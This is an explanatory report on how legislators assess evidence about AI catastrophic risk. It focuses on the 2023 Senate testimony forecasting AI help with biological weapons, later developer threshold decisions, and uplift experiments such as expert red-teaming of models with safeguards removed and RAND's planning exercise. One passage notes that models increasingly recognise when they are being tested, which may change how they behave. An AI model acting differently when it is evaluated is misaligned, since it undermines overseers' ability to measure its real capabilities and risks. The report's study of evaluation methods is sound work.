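# How policymakers assess near-term AI capabilities against claims of catastrophic risk

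## Capabilities, risks and how legislatures take evidence

Since 2023, legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom have taken evidence on whether artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to a catastrophe, an event that causes very large loss of life or damage (the numerical threshold differs between laws and reports). They also hear how AI may benefit medicine, science and the economy. Most of the evidence concerns large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that answer questions, write code and, with software tools, carry out tasks. Often one witness describes what a system does today, while another describes what its successors may do in three years. The committee must use both accounts to settle a single bill or set of recommendations.

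Legislators can easily confuse what AI can do now with what it might do later. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. At one of them, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of tools that might one day help with climate change and cancer, but added that current systems "aren't yet capable of doing these things". At the next, the subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Leach argues that senators often dropped witnesses' qualifications in this way. The study relies on selected quotations rather than a count, so it cannot show how common this was, and Blumenthal may have had future uses in mind. Still, someone who read only the second transcript would not learn that Altman had said the systems of the time could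 not do this.

### Four kinds of statement

A navigation app can illustrate four kinds of statement that witnesses make. If an observer has watched the app draw a workable route between two addresses under stated conditions, that is a demonstrated capability, whether or not anyone relies on it in daily life. If drivers with the app reach unfamiliar addresses six minutes sooner on average than drivers with a paper map, that is a measured uplift, meaning an improvement over a baseline of what the same people would manage without the app. A traffic planner who puts a 70% chance on the app shortening the average commute within three years is making a forecast. A story in which the app sends a whole city down one road during an evacuation is a scenario, which is coherent but has no estimated likelihood.

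An uplift figure means little without its baseline. A navigation app, for example, looks far more useful when its users are compared with drivers who have no map than with drivers who have one. For AI, the usual baseline is an internet search. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an uplift study as one that compares how well people do a task with an AI system and how well they do it with, for instance, internet access only. Asking people whether the system helped them is no substitute for this comparison. The report cites a study in which experienced programmers believed that AI was speeding them up on complex coding tasks when it was slowing them down by 19%. The tools have improved since, so the figure should not be applied to current ones, but the difference between what the programmers believed and what was measured is a reason to want a control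 group. Where the task is dangerous, treaties and security law may forbid testing it directly, so researchers use harmless procedures that resemble it. A committee then has to judge how closely those procedures match the dangerous task, as well as what the results show.

Forecasts and scenarios are speculative because no observation can settle them yet, but they may still be true. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, AI systems could not reliably pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine; three years later, Bengio and colleagues report, the leading ones did. A witness who predicted this in 2022 would have been speculating, but would have been right. Other predictions from that year could have sounded just as confident and failed, so legislators should judge a speculative claim by the reasoning behind it rather than dismiss it for being speculative.

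Results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be afterwards, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". Many of these tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks on which developers score their systems. One medical study followed more than 300,000 real interactions and found that models with strong benchmark scores still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. Tests can also understate what a model can do. Outside teams have reportedly drawn more hacking ability out of some models than the tests before release had found, and models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which may change how they behave. Test results alone therefore do not establish that a model causes harm in the world or that it lacks an ability.

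### Threat models and their arithmetic

Claims about catastrophe usually combine several of these statements. A threat model arranges them as a chain from an actor to a harm, listing each step that must succeed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) builds its chain from four quantities: the number of actors who try, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage from a completed attack. It estimates these quantities first for attackers who make little or no use of AI, which gives a baseline risk, and then for attackers with an LLM. The difference between the two risks is the marginal risk, the part attributable to the LLM.

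If a hypothetical attack requires five steps, each with a 50% chance of success regardless of what happens at the others, the chance of completing all five is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 3%. If an AI system raises the chance of success at one step to 90%, the overall chance becomes 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. One witness could say that the system nearly doubles the risk, another that it adds less than three percentage points, and both would be correct. The risk nearly doubles whatever the odds at the other four steps, but the percentage-point increase depends on those odds. If one of those steps had only a 1% chance of success, the overall chance would rise from about 0.06% to 0.11%.

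The weak assumption here is that the steps are independent, because people who are good at one step tend to be good at the next. Suppose half the would-be attackers are competent and succeed at any given step 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate at each step is still 50%, but the competent half complete the whole chain 59% of the time and the others almost never do. The chance across the group is therefore about 30%, more than nine times the estimate that assumes independence.

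One way to handle this is to estimate the chance of success at each step only among those who completed the earlier steps. The cyberattack model in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) uses these conditional probabilities. In the mixed group above, they would be 50%, 82%, 89%, 90% and 90%, since anyone who completes the first step is probably competent. Multiplying them gives the correct 30%.

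Correlation also changes how much the AI system's help matters. If the system raises everyone in the mixed group to a 90% success rate at one step, an uplift study of that step would find the same average gain as before, from 50% to 90%. But the chance of a completed attack would hardly change, because the competent attackers were already at 90% and the rest would still fail at the other four steps.

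The right-hand column below is for an attacker who can restart the whole chain after a failure, up to ten attempts in all, assuming the same odds each time.

| Invented case | One attempt | Up to ten attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every attacker has a 50% chance at each step | 3% | 27% |
| Same, with one step raised to 90% | 6% | 44% |
| Half the attackers at 90% per step, half at 10% | 30% | 50% |
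| Same, with one step raised to 90% for everyone | 30% | 50% |

In the mixed group the figure stays at 50%, because nearly all the competent attackers have succeeded by then and further attempts barely help the others. Assuming ten attempts without consequences is generous where a failure uses up scarce materials or alerts the police, and less so for work that somebody can repeat unnoticed at a computer. Murray and colleagues estimate the number of actors and the number of attempts separately because an AI system could raise the risk without changing any probability in the chain, by drawing in more people or letting each of them work faster.

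How many steps to divide the chain into is a matter of judgement. Murray and colleagues point out that narrow steps are easier to estimate and show where a safeguard would take effect. But a detailed chain leaves out routes nobody thought of, and experts may picture different mechanisms at different steps, so that the product of their estimates describes no coherent attack. Murray and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer would accept the numbers without scrutiny. They sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and the expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it is the result from one reviewer, in a field with a long record of real attacks to compare against.

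Without a record of past events, expert estimates of a risk can differ widely. Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, found expert estimates of the yearly chance of a nuclear terrorist attack that ranged from one in three billion to more than one in two. They contrast this with car insurance, where past accidents supply a frequency and any two analysts with the same data should reach the same answer. For an event with almost no history, a probability expresses the analyst's degree of belief, and two analysts can both follow the laws of probability and still disagree. Downes and Hobbs conclude that numerical estimates of such a risk mislead, and that the best use of a model is to find the step at which experts disagree. That seems more useful to a committee, which can question witnesses about the disagreement.

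### Two ways of being wrong

A legislature that acts on uncertain evidence can restrict a technology that was harmless and useful, or permit one that was dangerous. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a restriction would cost $2 billion a year in lost benefits and would halve the chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The restriction would be worth its cost only if the yearly chance of disaster without it were above 0.4%. If estimates of that chance were as far apart as those for nuclear terrorism, some would be above 0.4% and others below it, so the calculation would not show whether to restrict the technology.

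Money is also a poor measure for comparing the two losses. A needless restriction deprives people of benefits they never see. A treatment may arrive some years late, and the patients who would have had it do not know whom to blame. A legislature can repeal the law but cannot undo the delay. The harm from a wrongly permitted technology may come all at once, fall on people who had no part in the decision, and be irreversible. Some permissions are also hard to withdraw. Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot recall an open-weight model, one whose internal parameters anyone can download, once they have released it.

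The standard of proof policymakers require affects whether they are more likely to act too late or to regulate needlessly. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that too high a standard leads to systematic neglect of certain risks, and note that calls for better evidence helped to delay action on tobacco in the 1960s and on fossil fuels in the 1980s. The danger turned out to be real in both cases, so they illustrate the first error but don't show how often the second occurs. The paper also proposes that regulation begin with measures that produce evidence, which does not depend on these precedents. Bengio and colleagues, who call the choice between acting early and waiting an "evidence dilemma", add that hasty rules can entrench measures that do not work.

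### How evidence reaches lawmakers

Witnesses testify at US congressional hearings only by invitation, and committee staff often interview them beforehand, according to the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015). The chair, who comes from the majority party, makes the final decision on whom to invite. In the House, minority members may call their own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing, but they rarely have to invoke this rule because the majority usually agrees to invite the people they ask for, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025). The majority still sets the date and subject, and need not hear testimony outside that subject. The balance of a panel therefore reflects a negotiation between parties, and two witnesses who disagree may represent an even split among experts or a very lopsided one.

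Who testifies also depends on the purpose of the hearing. *How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, covers 74,082 hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. About a quarter of the witnesses came from federal agencies, and around 8% came from think tanks and universities combined. Committees invited researchers and officials at higher rates when they had no bill in front of them, and trade associations, unions and membership groups at higher rates when they did. Analytical evidence therefore tends to come early, and members hear more from those a bill would affect once they are considering its text. After Congress abolished its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, the committees that had relied most on in-house information invited far fewer technical and scientific witnesses, perhaps because they needed expertise to know whom to ask.

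Legislators may not listen closely to the researchers they do invite. *Scientists in Congress*, by Ban, Park and You, found that members of both parties grandstand more when they question witnesses from universities and think tanks, particularly on polarized issues, and that Republicans do so more than Democrats. The parties also draw on largely different research. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, by Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), cites work by Furnas and colleagues which found that, of the scientific papers cited by congressional committees and party-aligned think tanks, only 5% were cited by both sides.

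Closed briefings and invitation-only forums, such as the series on AI that the Senate held in 2023, let legislators hear evidence that cannot be given at a public hearing. Officials can discuss classified material, and companies can describe test results they would not publish. This is important for AI because much of the data on weapons risks is classified and developers keep many of their findings private. However, outsiders cannot check evidence they did not hear. The organisers also choose who attends, and no rule entitles the minority party to call its own witnesses.

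In the United Kingdom, select committees do much of this work. Members choose a line of inquiry, publish terms of reference and usually invite written evidence from anyone. Academics, think tanks, lobby groups and interested individuals commonly submit it, according to the Institute for Government, a London think tank. The committee then questions witnesses in person and may hire specialist advisers by the day. The government normally replies within two months of the committee's report, according to UK Parliament's *Select Committees*. Ministers can reject every recommendation, but they have to do so on the record.

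An open call for evidence brings in people a committee chair would not have thought to invite, but it favours those with the time and staff to write, and the submissions take work to read. US agencies must invite public comment on proposed rules, and the volume can be large. Tran and colleagues gathered 13,698 comments on AI and kept 2,664 after removing short submissions, mass mailings and unusable files. Earlier scholars had warned that companies can gain influence over regulators by overwhelming them with technical material. In these comments, businesses supplied less evidence than others at the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law.

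Governments can also commission experts to review the literature. The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of a summit of governments at Bletchley Park in 2023. More than 100 experts contribute, an advisory panel includes nominees from over 30 countries, and the report makes no policy recommendations. It has room to compare studies, unlike a witness with five minutes to speak. Its scope still limits which evidence policymakers see. The 2026 edition covers only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias, privacy and copyright, which the previous edition covered. Review by so many people is also slow. The report's leaders conceded in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one edition a year could not keep up, and they began publishing shorter updates in between. The 2026 edition appeared in February and covers evidence published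 before December 2025, so a committee that consulted it in the autumn was reading capability figures that were most of a year old.

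## The 2023 Senate testimony on AI and biological attacks

On 25 July 2023 Senator Blumenthal's subcommittee heard three witnesses on how to regulate AI: Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models; Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who later led the *International AI Safety Report*; and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Amodei gave the senators a forecast about biological weapons that ran to July 2026, so its accuracy can now be assessed.

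In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), Amodei sorted the risks of AI into three periods. Short-term risks, such as bias, breaches of privacy and misinformation, came from systems already in use or about to be. Medium-term risks would arrive in two to three years, when AI might be good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse it to cause large-scale destruction, particularly through biology. Long-term risks would come from increasingly autonomous systems and, at the extreme, included existential threats to humanity. Amodei thought the long-term risks were potentially real but too abstract for policymakers to tackle directly, and he asked the senators to concentrate on the medium term.

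The forecast rested on a six-month study by Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts. They examined steps in producing a biological weapon that require specialist knowledge not found through Google or in textbooks. Amodei wrote that the AI systems of the time could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". He then forecast, as a "straightforward extrapolation" from this demonstrated capability, a substantial risk that AI could supply the rest of the knowledge in two to three years "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place".

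The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows that Amodei left out the condition when he gave his opening statement aloud. Later in the hearing, according to the *Transcript* by Hendrix (2023), he described the biological risks as "likely to come in two to three years", which is a stronger claim than a substantial risk. Near the end he named 2025 and 2026, with some chance of 2024, and restored the condition. Bartz's Reuters article, *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*, reported that AI could not yet help to build a biological weapon, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) did not mention what current systems could do.

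Amodei also explained why he was building a technology he considered so dangerous. He expected that within a few years it could greatly speed up treatments for diseases such as cancer, lower the cost of energy and transform education. He argued that if the United States gave it up, adversaries would develop it instead. He also said that the best protections against powerful AI often require powerful AI, so a company at the frontier could both develop those protections and warn of what was coming. He offered no study to support his forecast of the benefits. Like his forecast of the danger, it assumed that AI would soon become much better at science.

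### What the other witnesses and the senators added

Bengio made a stronger claim than Amodei about current risks. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he called the use of AI as an intentionally harmful tool "already a possibility with present systems", because AI gave untrained people access to specialist methods. He was less certain about the longer term, and put human-level AI between a few years and a couple of decades away. When Blumenthal suggested that all three witnesses thought superhuman AI was perhaps a couple of years off, Bengio agreed that the trend was worrying but repeated the wider range.

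Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, cited a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which students questioned chatbots for an hour. The chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens and gave guidance on obtaining them. Bengio's testimony linked to the paper on this exercise, so both professors were relying on the same evidence. Russell reported no comparison with what the students could have found through a search engine, and nobody tested whether they could have acted on the advice. He still concluded that regulators should remove from the market any system that gives guidance on biological weapons.

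Senators of both parties said that Congress should act, but only Blumenthal asked the witnesses about biological risk, and he accepted the forecast without challenging it. He wanted a new agency to license developers, oversee tests and fund research on countermeasures. He dismissed the voluntary commitments that seven companies had made at the White House the week before as "unspecific and unenforceable". Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, was more worried that a handful of corporations would control AI, and he questioned Amodei about investors, Taiwanese chip factories and the pay of contractors in Kenya. Marsha Blackburn, also a Republican, compared AI with social media, whose makers had not intended the harm it did to children, and asked about privacy and musicians' earnings. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, asked about faked election material and telephone scams.

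### From more computing to a weapon

Amodei wrote that one can roughly measure the power of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, their speed and the effectiveness of the training algorithms. He estimated that the number of chips was growing two to five times a year, that chip speed was doubling every one to two years and that algorithms were becoming twice as efficient each year. Since doubling every two years means growing about 1.4 times a year, these estimates imply that power grows between about 6 times (2 × 1.4 × 2) and 20 times (5 × 2 × 2) a year. The total growth is 32 to 400 times over two years and about 180 to 8,000 times over three.

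All of these figures describe what goes into an AI system. While working at OpenAI, Amodei had been among the first to document that systems improve smoothly as these inputs grow. But his forecast was about whether a person could complete a dangerous task, and he gave no measurement connecting that to the inputs. For the forecast to hold, general improvement would have to make models reliable at the particular steps where the 2023 models failed. People with little training would then have to recognise the correct answers and act on them with real materials. They would also face obstacles where advice may be little help, such as obtaining those materials unnoticed.

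An invented example shows how much the first of these links matters. Suppose a weapon requires five hard pieces of knowledge and a model gets each one right 20% of the time, independently of the others. The table gives the chance that the model gets all five right after different amounts of growth, under two assumptions about how quickly its errors decline.

| Growth in effective computing | Errors halve with each tenfold increase | Errors fall by a tenth with each tenfold increase |
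| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 32 times (two years, slowest) | 19% | 0.3% |
| 8,000 times (three years, fastest) | 76% | 2% |

Both columns are consistent with everything Amodei said about chips and algorithms. But after three years of the fastest growth, the model can usually supply all the missing knowledge in one column and almost never in the other. To choose between them, a senator would have needed results from models of different sizes on the same steps.

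Anthropic had some evidence of this kind. The day after the hearing, it published *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), in which it reported indications that larger models were more capable in this area and said it expected software tools to help them further. It published no figures, so outsiders could not tell how steep the improvement was.

Russell doubted that more computing power alone would produce artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at every kind of task. He thought that several conceptual breakthroughs were missing and that developers might be running out of good text to train on. He and Amodei could both have been right, because a model can help with one production process without matching people at everything. No senator asked them to discuss this, though it would have been useful. Blumenthal had already cited Amodei's three factors in his opening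 remarks as a reason to think that the worst biological dangers might be less than two years away.

### What senators could check

Amodei told the senators that he would describe the study "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered to brief any of them privately. He added that government officials and private research institutes had already received briefings and had all found the results disquieting. Senators could not judge from his account whether that reaction was justified.

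Anthropic published slightly more detail the next day. Experts had spent more than 150 hours red-teaming the model, acting as adversaries and looking for harmful answers. They used a version without the monitoring and enforcement tools that protected the public one. The model sometimes produced accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge, but not often in most of the areas they studied. Anthropic concluded that an LLM without safeguards could speed up an attacker's work compared with internet access alone, but that this effect was "likely small today". It still listed measuring the speed-up against a search engine as a future experiment, so the comparison rested on the experts' judgement and had not been tested.

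Blumenthal praised Anthropic for using world-class experts and contrasted it with another company that, he said, had given the task to graduate students. He asked whether a law should require testers to be qualified, and Amodei agreed that the level of expertise had to be very high. Experts are better at spotting correct answers and getting useful information from a model, so their results do not show how a beginner would fare. A beginner may not know what to ask, and may be unable to tell the good answers from the many bad ones that an unreliable model produces. Rocco Casagrande, a biosecurity specialist, described red-team work to a Senate forum later that year.

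Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the details, since a list of the steps where AI helps would be useful to an attacker. But it could safely have published how many steps the experts examined, how they marked the answers, what share were right and how that share changed with the size of the model. The subcommittee could also have asked government scientists to inspect the full results and say publicly whether they supported the forecast. Amodei wrote that it would be natural for governments and third parties to lead this kind of testing.

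### The company's interest in its own warning

When a company warns that its product is dangerous, it also advertises the product's power. If a model may soon help with the hardest steps in biology, investors and customers can infer that it will help with many other tasks. Rules can also favour the company. If a mandatory set of safety tests cost $20 million for each new model, a firm that spends $1 billion on training would hardly notice, but a rival with $40 million would lose half its budget. Amodei also warned that the most capable openly released models were on "a very dangerous path", and those models compete with Anthropic's.

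Hawley got Amodei to confirm that Google had reportedly invested $300 million for at least 10% of Anthropic. Hawley objected that what counts as ethical use would depend on who controlled the technology, and that a company funded by advertising would decide in its own favour. He did not accuse Amodei of inventing the danger. Blumenthal worried that the industry might capture a new agency meant to regulate it, and wanted citizens to be able to sue as a check. Bengio argued that research on defences against rogue AI should stay outside profit-making companies.

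The rules Amodei proposed would have applied to Anthropic too. It would have had to meet strict security standards and could not have released a model that failed the tests. He wrote that such standards might slow AI development substantially and that this "may be a necessary outcome", which suggests that he wasn't only trying to sell more AI. His fellow witnesses, who did not run AI companies, also supported licensing and independent testing. This is a fair answer to the charge that he wanted rules only for others, but the worry about smaller rivals remains because complying with the same rules can cost some companies far more than others.

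Anthropic's incentive also changes over time. In 2023 it could gain from saying that dangerous models were on the way. Once it has a model to sell, it gains from finding that the model falls below the level at which it must add costly protections or hold back a release. A 2026 risk report by Anthropic assesses weapons risks and, in another chapter, describes the benefits of the company operating at the frontier. A committee can address both incentives by having someone without a stake examine the evidence.

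### How the forecast turned out

Anthropic's safety policy sets capability thresholds, levels of dangerous capability at which the company has promised stronger safeguards. In May 2025, 22 months after the hearing, it applied these safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, as a precaution. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) covers trials of whether the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, red-teaming by experts and several tests of virology knowledge. The results did not establish that the model gave the degree of help the policy was meant to guard against, but the company could not rule it out.

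OpenAI reasoned similarly that summer. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks online, and treated it as having "High" biological capability, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In August it took the same precaution with the reasoning version of GPT-5. Because the safeguards cost money and can block legitimate biologists, these decisions are some evidence that two competing companies took the danger seriously at about the time Amodei had predicted. But neither company had shown that a beginner could make a weapon.

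By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, gives this definition and states that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the threshold. The higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. CB-1 is closer to the 2023 forecast, which was about AI widening the range of people able to carry out an attack.

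In June 2026, a month before the three-year forecast period ended, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, the lower of two levels, but not CB-2. It called the judgement about CB-2 "much less clear" than for earlier models. It thought the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the company found it "difficult to say" whether the model would be enough for people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model from the same month, gave only limited help to people who could not otherwise develop biological weapons. On 24 July, the day before the forecast period ended, Anthropic again treated a new model, Claude Opus 5, as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

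The position was much the same in the autumn. In September, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching the lower threshold, meaning that it applied the matching safeguards, which it may do without being sure that the model has the capability. In November, it judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be below the higher threshold. Evidence from outside the company was mixed. Models had outscored expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, but a randomised trial found that mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether novices completed a core set of laboratory tasks.

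Amodei was therefore about right on when developers would have to take the danger seriously. His larger claim, that there was a substantial risk of AI filling in all the missing pieces, had been neither proved nor disproved when the period ended. Anthropic is a poor judge of the matter because it made the forecast, ran most of the tests and wrote the thresholds, which it can also change. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the higher threshold once referred to helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. The newer wording requires a model to be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the new test sounds harder to meet. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review, examined the public evidence after the model's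 September release. The newest automated test for the higher threshold that the reviewers knew of had appeared with an earlier model in May.

### Why the absence of an attack settles little

Nobody had used AI to carry out a large-scale biological attack by July 2026, but this does not show whether Amodei's forecast was right or wrong. He forecast what AI would be able to do if companies took no precautions, and the largest companies did take precautions. Those precautions may have prevented an attack, or AI may not have developed the capabilities he forecast even without them.

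Such attacks would probably be rare even without the safeguards. Suppose the chance of one is 0.1% a year without AI's help and 1% with the help of a model that lacks them. Three years would pass without an attack 99.7% of the time in the first case and 97% in the second. Someone who began by thinking the two cases equally likely would, after three years without an attack, still put the chance of the more dangerous one at about 49%, so the record would barely help them judge whether the risk had risen tenfold.

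The condition is also hard to apply worldwide. One developer may protect its model well while another releases an open-weight model whose protections users can remove. Amodei raised this possibility, along with theft. Only some models had guardrails in 2026, so nobody can say without qualification that the condition was met.

Capability is easier to examine, because researchers can test a model with its safeguards switched off, as Anthropic's experts did in 2023. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with different levels of safeguards. An evaluator with access to the less protected version could measure the capability that was forecast without waiting for a disaster.

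### A forecast that could be scored

A forecast can be scored if two people who disagree about AI would have to agree on whether it came true. The table rewrites Amodei's forecast to meet that standard. The numbers on the right are invented, and he might have chosen different ones.

| Wording in 2023 | Wording that could be scored |
| --- | --- |
| "2-3 years" | By 25 July 2026 |
| "AI systems" | At least one model that a company has released, tested without its safeguards |
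| "Fill in all the missing pieces" | Science graduates new to the work complete every step of a harmless substitute procedure in at least 30% of attempts, and at least twice as often as similar people who have only a search engine |
| "Substantial risk" | A 40% probability |
| "If appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place" | No longer needed, because the test removes the safeguards |
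| Nothing on who decides | A body independent of the developers runs the trial and publishes its rules beforehand |

Biosecurity experts would have to agree in advance that the harmless procedure was about as difficult as the dangerous one. The trial would also need enough participants to have a good chance of detecting a doubling. If nobody ran the trial by the deadline, the forecast should be void, since otherwise a warning would be marked false because no one had tested it.

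Senators could still learn little about the forecaster from a single result, because something with a 40% chance fails to happen more often than not. They would learn more by asking for a separate probability for each hard step and each year. If a witness gave ten such forecasts at 40% and about four came true, a committee would have some reason to trust the witness's next forecast, whereas if none came true, it would have reason to discount the next one. The forecasts for the early steps would also have fallen due first, so senators would have learned within a year or so whether the extrapolation was on course.

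The subcommittee could have asked for most of this in 2023. Amodei had urged Congress to fund measurement research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency responsible for it, and his company called the comparison with a search engine a very important next experiment. If Congress had commissioned that comparison in autumn 2023, it could have had a first result well before July 2025, the earliest date in the written forecast.

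## The 2023 Senate forum and the first experiments on attack planning

When Amodei warned the Senate about biological weapons in July 2023, nobody had tested whether an AI model would help an attacker more than a search engine would. This was still true on 6 December, when the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and three colleagues held a forum on AI and "doomsday scenarios". Two witnesses with biosecurity expertise told the senators so, although one thought the danger was close and the other feared that Congress would overreact. Within two months, RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, and OpenAI had each published an experiment comparing people who had a model with people who had only the internet. Neither experiment found a statistically significant difference between the groups.

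The forum was the eighth in a series that Senator Schumer held behind closed doors, according to Axios' *Senate AI forums wrap for 2023 this week* (2023). *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023) explains that the organisers asked for statements of up to five pages in advance. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Schumer's office, lists 15 participants, including Bengio, Russell and staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. Outsiders have to judge the event by these statements and by what people told reporters afterwards.

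Senator Schumer asked in his opening statement whether AI could make it easier to create a deadly new pathogen, and said he wanted to discuss such risks "in concrete and sober terms" (*Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, 2023). Todd Young, a Republican who helped organise the forum, told reporters that there were many gradations between doomsday and no doomsday, and that he wanted a way to measure them (Washington Examiner, *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence*).

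### Several dozen questions, asked again and again

*Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (Casagrande, 2023) describes how his biosecurity company red-teamed Anthropic's models at Anthropic's request. His staff wrote several dozen questions about the gaps in knowledge that stop people from making a biological weapon, covering every stage of the work. An LLM can give a different answer each time, so they asked each question at least ten times. The models answered almost all of the questions accurately at least sometimes, and some critical ones nearly always.

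"At least sometimes" is an easy standard to meet in ten attempts. A model that answers a question correctly 30% of the time has a 97% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts, but a beginner would still have to recognise the right answer.

His second finding was more directly relevant to Amodei's forecast. Gryphon worked with the developers to test versions that simulated the models' performance several months or a year earlier. It used more than a dozen questions, asked 10,000 times, and the earlier versions were "significantly less able" to answer them. Casagrande inferred that the next generation would make fewer mistakes. He wrote that if he had done the study a year earlier, he would probably have concluded that the risk was low, and that a year later, models that could truly help an attacker might already be available.

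The July hearing had no evidence of this kind. But Casagrande gave no percentages, and with so many repetitions even a trivial improvement can be statistically significant. If each version answered a question 10,000 times, a rise from 50% to 51.4% would pass the usual significance test. The senators could tell that the models were improving but not how fast. Casagrande's prediction of "next year" was probably a little early, since Anthropic first applied its stronger safeguards in May 2025.

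### The missing baseline

Titus (2023), in *Written statement of Alexander J. Titus, PhD*, reported that every assessment he had seen from this kind of red-teaming suggested the models could be useful to an attacker. Titus, who studied AI and the life sciences at the University of Southern California, had spoken to many people doing this work. He asked each team how much of the same knowledge was on the internet and how much the model added to the existing risk. To his knowledge, nobody had yet made that comparison.

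He asked Congress to set up a way to measure baselines and track changes from them. For LLMs, that meant checking how easily people could find the same information online. For biological AI models, which specialists use to design proteins and other biological material, it meant testing how well the models could produce something wholly new. He also wanted economists, doctors, drug developers, patients and ethicists to help weigh any restriction, because until then the discussion had mostly involved AI developers and biosecurity specialists.

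Titus then described a doomsday scenario that he said was rarely discussed, in which fear leads to needless restrictions on AI in biotechnology. In this scenario, people die because drugs arrive late, and others go hungry because food production has stalled. His warning had the same weakness he saw in the warnings about weapons, because it described a plausible harm without measuring it. He did not estimate how many people might be affected or say which restrictions would cause the harm.

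Casagrande agreed with Titus about the evidence. He called it a "major shortcoming" of his own work that nobody had run a large enough experiment to show how, or how much, LLMs could help an attacker. But he wanted concerted action before the models became good enough to help, while Titus wanted Congress to act only on specific risks and to weigh the drawbacks of each restriction.

Mądry (2023), in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, also called for better evidence, writing that OpenAI wanted to move from hypothetical scenarios to measurements. But Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, did not include measurement among the four points on which he thought everyone could agree: AI's potential for both good and harm, the value of open-source competition, the need for guardrails, and research on making AI systems do what people intend.

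### RAND's planning exercise

An experiment like the one Titus wanted was already under way. Mouton, Lucas and Guest published the results in January 2024 in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. They assigned 12 teams of three researchers to four invented scenarios, in which the attackers ranged from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a model called LLM A, and one had the internet and a model called LLM B. RAND did not name the models, which were available in summer 2023.

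The teams had seven weeks, and no member could spend more than 80 hours on the task. Each team wrote a plan but carried out no laboratory work. Four experts in biology and four in security then scored the plans from 1 (entirely unworkable) to 9 (without flaws). They first scored the plans separately, then heard the reasons for the lowest and highest scores and scored again.

Each plan received one score for its biology and another for its operational side, meaning how practical the rest of the attack was. Mouton and colleagues multiplied the two scores and took the square root, so a plan that scored 3 on both got 3 overall, but one that scored 5 and 1 got only 2.2. The lower result reflects the fact that an attack with one hopeless part is likely to fail even if the other part is good.

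The table shows the difference between the teams with a model and the internet-only teams, in points on the nine-point scale. The p-value in brackets is the probability of a difference at least that large if the model had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

| Teams with | Overall viability | Biology | Operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLM A | +0.12 (p = 0.87) | −0.50 (p = 0.68) | +0.88 (p = 0.14) |
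| LLM B | −0.56 (p = 0.25) | −1.00 (p = 0.22) | −0.25 (p = 0.56) |
| Either model | −0.22 (p = 0.64) | −0.75 (p = 0.37) | +0.31 (p = 0.41) |

None of these differences was significant, and most suggested that the models made plans slightly worse. No team, with or without a model, produced a plan that the judges considered satisfactory.

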